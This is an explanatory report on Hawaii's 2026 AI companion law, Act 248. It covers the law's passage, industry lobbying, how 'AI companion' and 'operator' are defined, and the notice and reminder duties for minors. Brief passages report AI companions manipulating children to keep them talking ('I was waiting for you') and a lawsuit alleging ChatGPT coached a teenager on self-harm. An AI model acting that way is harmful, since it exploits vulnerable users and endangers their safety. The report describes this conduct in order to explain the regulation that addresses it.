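# Hawaii's 2026 AI companion law (Act 248): what it requires, how to comply and how it is enforced

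## The Hawaii law and how it was passed

Act 248 of 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act, is a Hawaii consumer protection law on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to keep up something like a friendship or romance with their users. It began as Senate Bill 3001 (SB 3001). Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14, 2026, and it took effect that day. The act adds one section to chapter 481B of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices.

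The duties fall on operators, meaning people or companies that develop an AI companion and make it available to the public. Some duties protect every user. Others apply only when the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18 (a "known minor"). In outline, the enacted text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires an operator to:

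- tell users that the companion is AI, if a reasonable person would take it for a human;
- show known minors either a disclaimer that stays on screen, or a notice at the start of each session plus an hourly reminder to take a break;
- adopt a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, with reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service, and use evidence-based methods to measure the risk;
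- avoid presenting the companion as professional mental health care, and take reasonable measures to stop it from passing as human in a crisis or encouraging serious violence;
- keep certain rewards, pressure to stay and sexual content away from known minors, and give them and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings;
- report each year to the state's Behavioral Health Administration, from January 1, 2028.

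Any violation of the Act counts as an unfair or deceptive act or practice, which Hawaii's general consumer protection statute already bans. The Act does not give individuals a right to sue over violations.

### What an AI companion is

The Act defines an AI companion by a combination of three behaviours: the software stores what a user has told it, asks unprompted how the user feels, and keeps up a continuing conversation about the user's private life. The conversation itself is the product, whereas a search tool just answers a question and a customer-service bot does a task such as looking up a bill or sending a call to the right department.

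In March testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), Mick Tobin, co-founder of the youth advocacy group Young People's Alliance, said a companion might ask a child "where were you yesterday? I was waiting for you", or offer a gift that the child can see only by continuing to talk. Tobin's main real-world example was My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. According to Tobin, Snapchat pins it to the top of every teenager's chat list, it remembers earlier conversations, and children treat it like a friend.

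In testimony for the same hearing, Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, cited a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. In the survey, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly. A third used them for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support, friendship and romance.

In the Act's opening findings, the legislature raised concerns about systems that simulate emotion or companionship in ways that may confuse or harm minors, and about design features that lengthen use, such as game-like rewards and simulated attachment. It was also concerned about minors who turn to chatbots for mental health guidance or crisis help that the systems cannot properly give, and minors who may believe they are talking to a human or a sentient being. Its last concern was harmful material, namely sexualized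 content, grooming and encouragement of self-harm.

The findings cite little evidence. They refer to "reporting, academic research, and public safety investigations" without naming any. The only case they cite, a New Mexico jury verdict against Meta, concerned social media, not chatbots. They also caution that regulation should avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents to check ages, a concern that shaped the rest of the law.

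### From introduction to signature

When a Hawaii committee amends a bill, it issues a numbered draft, marked S.D. in the Senate and H.D. in the House. If the two chambers cannot agree, negotiators from both write a conference draft (C.D.). SB 3001 went through five committee drafts before the conference draft that became law. The dates and votes below come from the legislature's status log, as reproduced in *SB 3001* (2026), a page in the bill tracker of the Honolulu news outlet Civil Beat.

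| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Introduction in the Senate | |
| February 10 | Senate commerce and labor committees (S.D. 1) | 3–0 in each, two members excused from each |
| March 4 | Senate Judiciary Committee (S.D. 2) | 5–0 |
| March 10 | Senate floor | 25–0 |
| March 18 | House economic development committee (H.D. 1) | 6–0 |
| March 24 | House consumer protection committee (H.D. 2) | 11–0 |
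| April 1 | House judiciary committee (H.D. 3) | 8–0, three with reservations, two excused |
| April 14 | House floor | No votes against, three members with reservations |
| April 29 | Conference committee (C.D. 1) | House 5–0; Senate 4–0, one excused |
| May 6 | Final votes in both chambers | Senate 25–0; House none against, none excused |
| July 14 | Governor's signature | |

Officers of both chambers certified the May 6 passage in papers attached to the Act. The log doesn't include a count of House ayes, but it lists no votes against, no reservations and no absences, so both final votes were unanimous.

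No member voted against the bill at any stage, but its content changed a great deal. The original covered "conversational artificial intelligence services", a much wider class than companions. The first Senate committees cut several of its warnings and lengthened the time between reminders for minors from one hour to three. They explained in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) that witnesses had raised free-speech concerns and they wanted the bill to match similar laws in other states.

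By contrast, the House consumer protection committee then expanded the list of outputs that operators must try to keep from minors and deleted a list of exempt products, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (2026). The House judiciary committee added definitions and cut a duplicate clause, as requested in the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

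The Senate rejected the House version on April 16, and the conference committee rewrote it. The committee narrowed the bill to AI companions, removed most of the limits the House had added, and restored the hourly reminder. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists 17 changes but gives no reason for any of them.

One of the 17 changes moved up the date by which operators had to comply. As introduced, the bill would have taken effect on signature, but every later committee draft before the conference draft delayed the duties until July 1, 2027. (Those drafts also had unrealistic overall effective dates, July 1, 2050 and later July 1, 3000, which committees insert "to encourage further discussion".) The conference draft dropped the delay for everything except the annual report. An operator that had planned around the House version lost almost a year of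 preparation time and had about ten weeks between the final votes and the signature to get ready.

Green signed the Act at a ceremony on AI legislation, along with House Bill 2137, now Act 247, which lets people sue over unauthorized deepfakes. The Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) discusses "conversational AI systems" in general as background to SB 3001. This is the language of the earlier drafts, and it could lead readers to think the law is broader than it is.

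Child safety was the part of AI policy that Hawaii's legislators could agree on. Bills on algorithmic discrimination, developer transparency and human review of automated decisions stalled in committee during the session in which the Act passed. Civil Beat columnist Beth Fukumoto (2026) counted the Act among at least six similar state laws enacted in 2025 and 2026.

### The stricter bill that failed

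A rival bill, House Bill 1782 (HB 1782), was moving through the legislature at the same time. It dealt only with minors and went further than SB 3001 in several ways. As introduced, it let anyone injured by a violation sue for damages. It also required some providers to use age assurance, meaning methods for estimating or checking a user's age. Its maximum penalty was $15,000 per violation per day, while the drafts of SB 3001 at that time set $1,000 per violation, capped at $1 million per operator.

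HB 1782 passed the House on March 10 with no votes against it and the Senate on April 14 by 25–0. The House rejected the Senate's amendments and named its negotiators on April 22. Civil Beat's *HB 1782* (2026) marks the bill as failed. Its history of the bill ends on April 23 and lists no Senate negotiators or conference meeting. SB 3001's negotiators first met on April 24, and four of their five House members had also been named to negotiate HB 1782.

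The last version of HB 1782, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), barred private suits and left enforcement to the attorney general and the Office of Consumer Protection. Advocates often described the bill as the one that would have let families sue, but that was no longer true by the end. The last version also excused any provider that could document good-faith efforts to comply, a defense that Act 248 lacks, and called for reminders every three hours instead of every hour.

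It was still the tougher bill on age, and it had three requirements that Act 248 lacks. Every provider would have had to use age assurance to find out whether a user was a minor, so a company could not have avoided the rules by not asking users' ages. Providers would also have had to publish a plan for protecting minors, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially changed system.

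Some of HB 1782 survived in Act 248. The five concerns in Act 248's findings repeat HB 1782's almost word for word, and SB 3001 had no findings until the conference draft. Act 248's ban on outputs that discourage a known minor from leaving a conversation also resembles a clause in HB 1782's last version, but without two of that clause's limits. HB 1782 covered only personalized outputs, and only after the user had expressed a wish to stop.

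### What Google asked for and what it got

Google supported SB 3001 from its first Senate hearing. On March 24 it asked for one amendment, new wording on parental tools. By April 1, after the House consumer protection committee had made the bill stricter, Google was asking for three amendments. Staff marked both submissions as late, and the House judiciary committee adopted none of the requests. The conference committee's version came much closer to what Google had requested.

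The conference draft adopted almost word for word Google's April 1 proposal that operators make tools available to minors and their parents to manage "screen time and account settings". The House text had required tools for managing a minor's "privacy and account settings", and had extended them to parents "as appropriate based on relevant risks". The change removed privacy settings from the requirement, but operators can no longer decide that some parents do not need the tools.

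Google also asked the legislature to delete a paragraph limiting what a chatbot may say to minors, and it got most of what it wanted. In the version before the House judiciary committee, that paragraph had six items. One barred direct statements urging a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The other five covered claims to be human or sentient, simulated romance, two overlapping kinds of manipulation, and posing as a therapist. The House cut one of the manipulation clauses as a duplicate. The conference committee removed the remaining four but kept the item on sexual conduct. It also added the ban on discouraging a minor from leaving, which restores a little of what it had removed. A separate rule that protects all users still forbids presenting a companion as professional mental health care.

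Google's position on this paragraph is hard to reconcile with the rest of its testimony. The same submission praised the bill for requiring measures against "the simulation of romantic or sentient personas for minors", which were in the paragraph Google wanted removed. The sentence praising those measures had also appeared in Google's March 24 testimony, when the draft under consideration had no such rule, so it may be left over from an earlier version.

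In its third request, Google asked the House to restore the exemptions in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1* (2026), which covered customer-service bots, tools on narrow topics, voice assistants and any chatbot that is a feature within another kind of application. The conference draft has no such list, but it applies only to AI companions, so an ordinary customer-service bot falls outside the law anyway. For large platforms, the main loss was the exemption for built-in features. A companion inside a social media app gets no special treatment, and Representative Trish La Chica singled out the absence of "broad carveouts" when Hawaiʻi House Democrats' *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1* announced the final vote.

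Google got nearly all of one amendment it wanted and most of a second. It did not get the third, but the law was narrowed. Google may not have caused these changes, since wireless and internet companies had also asked for the exemptions and the conference committee gave no reasons.

### The charge that industry shaped the bill

The Young People's Alliance thought the influence began when the bill was drafted. Tobin opposed SB 3001 on March 24. On April 1, after the House added new limits, Tobin supported it with amendments but still told legislators that the bill was "likely written by Big Tech lobbyists", citing matching text that had appeared in other states.

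That claim drew on *Six states, one playbook*, a March report by the AI news outlet Transformer. The report compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho and found that all six closely followed the structure of a new Oregon law, with differences that favoured companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills limited who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone. In the critics' view, the wording of the rules on minors also let a company avoid them when it had good reason to suspect that a user was a minor but no confirmation. Google had backed the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role in drafting them.

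Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied to Transformer that he had not seen any model bill, and that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on particular provisions. He also made the opposite criticism of the rules on minors. He said a company cannot confirm that a user is a minor without invading privacy, so even Hawaii's standard might push companies into age verification.

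The bills are similar, but that does not establish who wrote them. Legislators often copy from other states, and Hawaii's first Senate committees cited parity as a reason for their changes. The charge also fits the final Act less well than the draft Tobin attacked. Of the three features Transformer flagged, the Act drops the exemption for built-in chatbots but keeps the bar on private suits and the "reasonable certainty" standard for age. Tobin's group and the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that works on AI accountability, had repeatedly objected to both.

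Much of the industry wanted a weaker bill than Google did. TechNet, a network of technology executives, complained in March that SB 3001 had gone beyond safety into data governance, though the House had already removed those data rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill on April 1, arguing that its definition could cover tutoring and language apps, and that it should protect only children under 13, as the main federal law on children's online privacy does. CTIA, the wireless trade association, and the broadband company Charter wanted the bill to exclude customer-service tools. The Entertainment Software Association wanted it to exclude video game characters, which it called part of a story and not "standalone AI companions". The narrower definition addresses most of these complaints about scope. The legislature did not lower the age limit, and the Act protects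 known minors up to 18.

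## Deciding whether a product is an AI companion and who its operator is

A company has duties under Act 248 only if its product is an AI companion and the company is that product's operator. The Act has no list of exempt products and no minimum number of users, so whether a company is covered depends almost entirely on how the Act defines "AI companion" and "operator".

### The three behaviours

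The exact wording of the three behaviours matters here. The text that the Hawaii State Legislature enacted requires an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The system must do this by:

1. keeping a record of earlier interactions or sessions and of the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and encourage ongoing engagement;
2. asking "emotion-based questions" that are "unprompted or unsolicited" and go "beyond a direct response" to the user's message; and
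3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because "and" joins the items, the natural reading is that a product must do all three. Under that reading, a chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their private lives, but never asks unprompted questions about feelings, is outside the Act.

An enforcer could argue that one or two of the behaviours are enough, citing section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a general rule for interpreting the state's laws that gives "or" and "and" each the meaning of the other or of both. That argument looks weak here because the items read as parts of a single description and first appeared in the draft that narrowed the bill. Still, a company can't be certain that "and" requires all of the behaviours.

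The wording on memory is ambiguous. "Prior interactions" could include earlier messages in the same conversation, which nearly every chatbot retains. But the definition also requires a "sustained" relationship and "ongoing engagement", which both suggest memory that lasts between sessions. A product with such memory probably remains an AI companion even if users can switch the memory off, because the definition depends on how the system is designed, not on how one person has set it up.

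A bigger issue is which questions the wording covers. A narrow reading would count only those in messages that the companion sends on its own initiative, such as a morning notification asking whether the user is still upset. A broader reading would also count a question inside an ordinary reply. Suppose a user asks for help with a résumé after losing a job, and the chatbot adds, "How are you coping?" The user didn't ask for that question, and it goes beyond the request. The words "or unsolicited" and "beyond a direct response" favour the broader reading, since they would add little if only messages initiated by the companion counted.

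To count as an AI companion under the Act, a product must also ask emotional questions. "I missed you" is an emotional appeal, but it isn't a question. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance gave legislators "where were you yesterday?" as a typical companion line. That is literally a question about whereabouts, so an enforcer would have to argue that the context makes it emotional.

The act does not define "matters personal to the user" either. Family, health and friendships clearly qualify. A bot that reports a bank balance is giving personal information, but it is not carrying on a dialogue about the customer's life.

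### What "designed to" means

The phrase "designed to" could refer to what the maker intended or to what the product does in use. The two rarely differ in conventional software, because a programmer wrote each feature. But much of a language model's behavior comes from training, so an assistant may ask about feelings even if the company never planned for it to.

The ordinary meaning of "designed" favours the maker's purpose. So does the wording on memory, which refers to information kept for particular ends.

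The arguments for looking at what the product does are better. The last version of HB 1782, a failed rival bill, covered a companion only if it was "marketed or intended to be used" for social, emotional or companionship purposes. Act 248 borrowed much of that bill's findings but not this test. Act 248 also mentions intent explicitly where a rule depends on it, as in its ban on unpredictable rewards for minors, which applies to rewards given "with the intent to encourage increased engagement".

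Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection supplied another argument on April 1, in testimony filed alongside that of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. The office wanted to delete "knowingly or intentionally" from the rule against presenting a chatbot as professional mental health care. It said that the state's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices does not require proof of intent, and that requiring it here would make enforcement harder. The House judiciary committee deleted the words, as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) records. If the definition depended on a company's private purpose, the state would similarly have to prove that purpose before it could enforce any duty in the Act.

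A court might take a middle position and infer the design from the instructions the company gave the model, the features it built, the success metrics it tracked and its advertising. Under that approach, a company with logs of its assistant behaving like a companion would find it hard to call the behaviour accidental, especially if it left the behaviour in place. Until a court settles the point, testing what the product does is safer than relying on what the company intended.

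### Applying the test to six products

Features differ between products and change with updates, so each row below starts from stated assumptions.

| Product and assumed features | Deciding point | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app with a lasting character that remembers users, asks how they feel and discusses their lives | Uninvited emotional questions, which are central to the product | AI companion |
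| General-purpose assistant with memory | Whether it asks uninvited emotional questions | Uncertain |
| Customer-service bot that handles orders and bills | No ongoing dialogue about the customer's life | Not an AI companion |
| Game character with AI-generated lines about the game's story | No dialogue about the player's own life | Not an AI companion |
| Talking toy that asks a child about feelings, friends and school | Whether it remembers the child between play sessions | AI companion if it does |
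| Therapy app with daily mood check-ins | Whether it simulates a relationship | AI companion if it acts as a confidant |

General-purpose assistants are the hardest products to classify, and their classification affects the most people. Many users tell them about private matters, and memory carries those matters into later conversations. Whether an assistant counts as an AI companion then depends on whether it asks emotional questions and simulates a relationship.

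Google's testimony shows how a company might argue that its assistant is not a companion. Google told the House judiciary committee that it had developed Gemini for users under 18 to "help prevent claims of sentience or the simulation of human-like relationships". If the safeguard works, this version does not do what the definition describes. But this is Google's own account, and "help prevent" allows for failures. The statement also covers only the version for minors, while the Act's crisis duties protect adults too, so Google would need a separate argument about the adult version.

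Act 248 also has no blanket exemption for general-purpose AI tools. The findings in HB 1782 included a statement that the legislature did not intend to regulate such tools if they pose no material risk of harm to minors. Act 248 repeats the concerns just before that statement but omits the statement itself. The omission doesn't bring every assistant under the Act, but it removes what would have been the industry's best evidence that the legislature meant to leave these tools out.

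Snapchat's My AI raises the same issue inside a social media app. As Tobin describes it, My AI comes close to meeting the requirements on memory and personal dialogue. If it meets them, whether it is an AI companion would depend on how often, if ever, it asks about feelings unprompted.

Whether a game character counts as an AI companion depends on what it talks about. The Entertainment Software Association's argument that a character is part of a story works well for a shopkeeper or a quest-giver, but fails for a character that remembers the player from week to week, asks whether school is still making them anxious and discusses the answer. A traditional dating game with prewritten lines is probably not covered, because the Act defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a fixed script does not do that.

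A toy such as a talking bear can qualify even if it doesn't look or sound human, because the Act refers to a "human-like relationship", not a human-like character. A toy that forgets everything when a child switches it off lacks the memory needed for a sustained relationship.

A therapy app may well do all three things: keep a record of moods, ask each morning how anxious the user feels, and discuss private troubles. Whether it simulates a relationship is less clear. An app with a named coach who "knows" the user and asks about an argument the user had yesterday probably does, but a mood questionnaire that produces a chart probably does not, even if a language model writes the questions.

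Tools for people with disabilities could raise similar problems. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organization, told the committee that many disabled residents use conversational AI for communication and cognitive support. A tool that also checks on its user's emotional state is not exempt from the Act just because its purpose is helpful.

### People who chat without an account

Under the Act, a person is a "user" only if they have or create an account or profile for the companion. The January text of SB 3001, as introduced in the Hawaii State Legislature, also covered people who used a service as guests. The first Senate committees removed guests and listed the change in their report as "clarifying" the definition.

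The change was substantive, because the extra protections for minors apply only when a *user* is a minor, and the crisis protocol deals with *user* prompts. A 15-year-old who opens a companion's website and starts typing without signing up may have neither protection. The basic notice that a companion is AI does not depend on having an account, because the test is what a "reasonable person interacting" with the companion would believe.

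A company that removed its sign-up page to escape the Act would be taking a risk, because the Act doesn't define "profile". A companion has to recognize returning visitors to simulate a sustained relationship, and the stored record it uses to do this could count as a profile.

It can also be unclear who counts as a user of a shared device. If a parent sets up a talking toy under their own account, the parent is plainly a user, but the child who talks to the toy may not be. A separate child profile would make the child's status much clearer. This gives toy makers an incentive to avoid child profiles, even though they are the obvious place for parental controls.

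### Who the operator is

An operator is a person who "develops and makes available an AI companion to the public". Every draft through the last House version had "develops or makes available". The conference committee changed "or" to "and", and the signed copy in Governor Green's (2026) *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* also has "and".

The change makes a large difference to resellers, yet the committee's report to the Hawaii State Legislature does not mention it. The report's list of changes ends with "technical, nonsubstantive amendments". An enforcer could argue that the switch belongs in that category and that the legislature never meant to exclude companies that only distribute companions. Section 1-18, which treats "and" and "or" as interchangeable, would support that argument. But both chambers passed the bill with the new word, and a court would normally assume that they meant something by the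 change.

The law expressly excludes app stores and search engines, but only if they "merely" provide access. A company that runs an app store and also builds its own companion is the operator of that companion. The words "to the public" probably exclude a system that an employer builds for its own staff. The definition is not limited to companies in Hawaii. The bill's official summary refers to "operators of AI companions in the State", but it carries a warning that it is not legislation.

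#### A start-up that uses another company's model

Suppose a start-up creates a companion called Kai. It writes Kai's personality, builds the memory and daily check-ins, and sells the app to the public. It pays to use a large AI company's model to generate Kai's replies.

The start-up develops Kai and makes it available, so it is the operator even though someone else trained the model. If Kai fails to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, the state would seek to hold the start-up responsible.

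The AI company has two defenses. First, it built a model, not the companion. Second, a model's developer is not liable under the Act for a violation by a system that a third party developed. This second defense does not protect the company if it sells a companion of its own. The Act also leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a claim that the model itself was defective, for example, would depend on those laws.

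The start-up may not be able to meet its duties alone. The model's supplier can release an update that changes how the model responds to distress, and the start-up may learn of the change late. Its contract with the supplier should therefore give it notice of changes, time to test them and enough technical information to run its own safeguards.

The operator is harder to identify when members of the public write characters on a platform that supplies the model, memory and app. Someone who writes a paragraph about a character's personality has arguably developed something. But the platform is the more likely operator, because it built the features that make the character a companion and publishes the result.

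#### A firm that resells a finished companion

Suppose a Honolulu phone company offers its customers a companion that a software firm built. The phone company adds its logo and collects a monthly fee, but changes nothing else.

The phone company makes the companion available but did not develop it, so on the plain wording it is not an operator. It would have been one under the earlier "or". The software firm developed the companion, so it is an operator if it makes the companion available to the public. It clearly does so if it also sells the app directly. If it deals only with phone companies, it could argue that they supply the public.

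If both arguments succeeded, the companion would have no operator and nobody would owe its users any of the Act's duties. A court would have good reason to avoid that result and could do so easily, because the definition does not require a developer to make a companion available *directly*. A firm that builds a product for resellers to sell to the public can fairly be said to make it available. The protection for model developers would not cover the firm, because it built the companion itself.

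The phone company's position also changes if it goes beyond adding a logo and writes the character's personality, decides what the companion remembers or schedules its check-ins, because it has then started to develop the product. A reseller that wants to stay outside the definition should leave those choices to the supplier and keep a record showing that the supplier made them.

HB 1782 would have avoided most of these questions. It covered anyone who "develops, deploys, or operates" a service, so the software firm and the phone company would both have had duties. The drawback is that two companies would have had to run or check the same safeguards.

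### How the scope changed

Before the conference committee rewrote it, SB 3001 covered any "conversational artificial intelligence service" open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation". This definition was broad enough to include a general-purpose assistant, so the early debate was about exemptions.

The January bill had six exemptions and a contradiction. It expressly covered chatbots integrated into social media platforms, then exempted any chatbot that was a feature within another application. The first Senate committees removed the words that covered integrated chatbots and kept the exemption, as the draft they sent to the Hawaii State Legislature shows. In March the House economic development committee added a seventh exemption, for customer service. The resulting Hawaii State Legislature draft exempted chatbots that were:

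- designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers;
- features within another application that was not itself a conversational service;
- limited to a narrow and discrete topic;
- designed and marketed mainly for commercial use by businesses;
- voice assistants for consumer electronic devices;
- for a business's internal use only;
- for customer service only.

The House consumer protection committee's draft deleted all seven exemptions but kept the broad definition. William Caron, a resident who commented on the bill, praised the deletion for closing "a significant loophole". Trade groups asked for the exemptions to be restored.

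CTIA said the bill now reached nearly all chatbots. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was also worried about wellness apps and research tools. Charter asked for less than either group. It requested four exemptions, for narrow topics, commercial products, internal tools and customer service, but not the ones for built-in features and voice assistants.

CCIA described its request as a return to the earlier House draft, but its proposed wording was broader. The House draft exempted voice-activated assistants on consumer devices, while CCIA and CTIA proposed exempting "voice- or text-activated" ones, which might have exempted a typed chatbot on a phone.

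In March, while the exemptions were still in the bill, the internet trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that the definition could reach medical triage assistants and legal self-help tools, and that the exemptions were too vague to rely on. It saw no workable standard for a "narrow and discrete topic". It also thought that a company whose platform serves both consumers and businesses could not tell whether the platform was designed "primarily" for commercial use.

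NetChoice's complaint about vagueness had merit, but a worse problem was that the exemptions could have excluded some of the products that most worried legislators. My AI could have been exempt as a feature within Snapchat. The maker of a talking toy could have claimed that it was a voice assistant for a consumer device, and the maker of a therapy app could have claimed that it covered only one topic. Deleting the exemptions dealt with all three cases, but it also left operators of billing bots having to write crisis protocols and file annual reports.

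The conference committee's definition avoids both problems because it classifies products by their behaviour. It covers companions whether they come as apps, toys or social network features, and it excludes billing bots. However, some of its terms are vague. The Act does not define "emotion-based", and the committee deleted the House's definitions of "emotional attachment" and "emotional dependency", which might have guided a court. A company could cite this vagueness in a constitutional challenge.

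The largest drawback of the narrower definition is that it may exclude chatbots that people turn to in distress. Imua Alliance cited a 2025 national study in which about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 used AI chatbots for mental health advice, two-thirds of them at least monthly. It also cited a California lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT coached a teenager on methods of self-harm before his death. Neither example is limited to products sold as companions. CTIA, while asking for exemptions, wrote that "general-purpose conversational AI services" were among the systems with documented risks. The House version would have required crisis protocols for those services, but the final Act requires them only if the service also behaves like a companion.

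A company can also take its product outside the Act by changing one behaviour. If a companion stops asking uninvited questions about feelings, it no longer meets one of the definition's three required elements, and on the ordinary reading none of the Act's duties apply. The change might make the product less absorbing, which is partly what the legislature wanted. But the companion could still remember its users, declare its love for them and talk for hours about their problems, and the company would have no duty under the Act to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

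The Act's duties apply only to an AI companion, but press coverage, like the governor's announcement, kept the broader language of the earlier drafts. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi State Legislature passes Artificial Intelligence Disclosure And Safety Act* reported that the final bill applied to operators of "conversational artificial intelligence platforms". The Act's purpose clause also still refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems, and an enforcer might cite that clause to support a broad reading of an unclear term.

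## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

For users in general, Act 248 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that a companion is AI only if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human. Known minors must get a notice in every case, even if the companion is a cartoon dragon that nobody would mistake for a person.

The operator can tell minors that they are talking to a machine through either a persistent disclaimer or timed notices. If it uses timed notices, it must show one at the start of each session and a break reminder at least once an hour during a "continuous" interaction. The break reminder must also repeat that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human.

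### When adults must get a notice

The duty to give the general notice depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so one user's confusion does not trigger it. That could leave some people unprotected. In the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), an attorney from the state's Office of Consumer Protection warned senators in February that AI that mimics empathy is more likely to deceive seniors and children. Yet an isolated 85-year-old who believes that a companion is a real friend has no right to a notice if most people would not make the same mistake.

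Many companion apps have "AI" in their name or advertising, and their operators could argue that no reasonable user would be misled. The argument gets weaker if the companion has a human name and photograph, sends voice messages, says it just got home from work, or claims to be human when a user asks. A language model's statements also vary from one conversation to the next, so an operator can't be sure none would mislead a reasonable person. Labeling every companion is simpler, because a clear label either satisfies the duty or prevents the mistaken belief that would trigger it.

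The Act does not specify when or how often this notice must appear. The opening screen is the obvious place, because users who first see the notice after a week of conversation may already have mistaken the machine for a person. The Act also does not define "clear and conspicuous", but a notice in the terms of service or behind a menu would be hard to defend.

The general notice must indicate that the companion is AI "and not human", while a persistent disclaimer for minors only has to disclose that they are interacting with AI. The wording "This is AI, not a human" covers both.

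### Break reminders are only for some minors

Act 248 doesn't require operators to remind adults to take breaks, however long the conversation lasts. An operator that shows minors a persistent disclaimer doesn't have to remind them either. Common summaries of the law are too broad on this point. The day after the signing, Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that operators must "encourage breaks during long conversations".

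Two official summaries also leave out the reasonable-person test, which is the condition on the general notice. In the Hawaii Office of the Governor's signing announcement, Representative Trish La Chica described the new measures as "requiring AI companions to identify themselves as non-human". The office's *Gov. Green Completes Bill Signing Season and Issues Veto Decision* says that operators must "disclose AI interactions".

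The last House draft of the bill also limited the reminders to known minors. The conference committee's report to the Hawaii State Legislature adds to the confusion by describing the earlier three-hour rule as covering "a user", so a reader could conclude that the bill once required reminders for adults too.

### Counting the notices in one evening

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose age the operator knows, chats with a companion from 7:00 to 10:20 pm without stopping.

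| Rule | Notice at the start | Break reminders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 248, persistent disclaimer | One, which stays on screen until 10:20 | None | 1 |
| Act 248, timed notices | 7:00 | 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00 | 4 |
| Earlier draft, timed notices every three hours | 7:00 | 10:00 | 2 |
| Act 248, if the user were an adult | One, if the companion could pass as human | None | 0 or 1 |

If the teenager had stopped at 9:50, they would have received two break reminders under the hourly rule and none under the three-hour rule.

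The bill as introduced would have required a reminder "at least every hour". At the February hearing, Google asked for the three-hour interval instead, to match California and New York and avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws". The State Health Planning and Development Agency listed hourly reminders among the features it said would reduce addiction-like behavior.

The conference committee restored the hourly rule but changed its wording. "At least once per hour" could mean one reminder at any point in each hour, so an operator might send one at 7:05 and the next at 8:55, almost two hours later. That reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose. A reminder every 60 minutes satisfies either reading.

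### What counts as a continuous interaction

The Act doesn't define "session" or "continuous", and people rarely chat for three hours without a pause, whether to eat dinner, answer a text message or do homework with the app still open.

Researchers who study chatbot use also have to decide when a new session begins. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity. It repeated the analysis with 60 and 90 minutes and got similar results. The Act does not adopt these cutoffs, but they are a sensible starting point for an operator that has to choose one and explain the choice.

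Suppose the same teenager stops at 8:40 and returns at 9:15. With a 30-minute cutoff, the evening counts as two sessions, and the operator must give opening notices at 7:00 and 9:15 and break reminders at 8:00 and 10:15. With a 60-minute cutoff, it counts as one session, with an opening notice at 7:00 and three break reminders, one of which would wait on the screen until the teenager came back. Both cutoffs produce four notices, but the longer one replaces an opening notice with a break reminder.

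A very short cutoff would be easy to abuse. If five minutes of silence ended a session, a teenager who paused for six minutes every 50 minutes would see an opening notice each time but never a break reminder. An enforcer could reasonably treat the whole evening as one continuous interaction. Switching between characters or devices raises the same issue, so a single clock for the whole account is safer.

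### Voice products and toys

A persistent disclaimer must be "visible", but the wording for timed notices doesn't include that word. The difference matters for a talking toy or a speaker with no screen. The maker could print "I am AI, not a person" on the case, which is arguably both persistent and visible. But the label might not count as a clear disclosure, because a young child may not be able to read it and nobody can see it in the dark.

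For devices without a screen, the safer choice is a spoken notice at the start of each session and another every hour. The Act describes the hourly notice as "appearing", which suggests a screen, but a court is unlikely to find that a device without one can never comply. Each notice should be in the language of the conversation, spoken at normal speed, and separate from the companion's other remarks.

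Oddly, this means that a toy maker that relies on spoken notices has to give break reminders, while the maker of a phone app can avoid them with a line of text.

A minor using a phone app may also not see a disclaimer on the chat screen, for example when talking to the companion with the phone in a pocket or replying to a message from the lock screen. An operator that relies on a persistent disclaimer needs to label lock-screen messages and add a spoken notice to voice calls, or meet the timed rules whenever the disclaimer isn't showing.

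### Does it help to tell people?

The notices are based on the idea that people who know they are talking to software will trust it less and become less attached to it. Experiments with labels support part of this idea. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which every participant received an AI-written reply, randomly labeled as written by a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies labeled as human more empathetic.

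But AI companions can still appeal to people who know they are talking to a machine. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reviews an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were accurately labeled. It also reports that confiding in a partner for 25 minutes brought emotional and relational benefits whether people thought the partner was human or AI. If confiding feels just as good after a disclosure, there is little reason to expect the disclosure to stop people from doing it.

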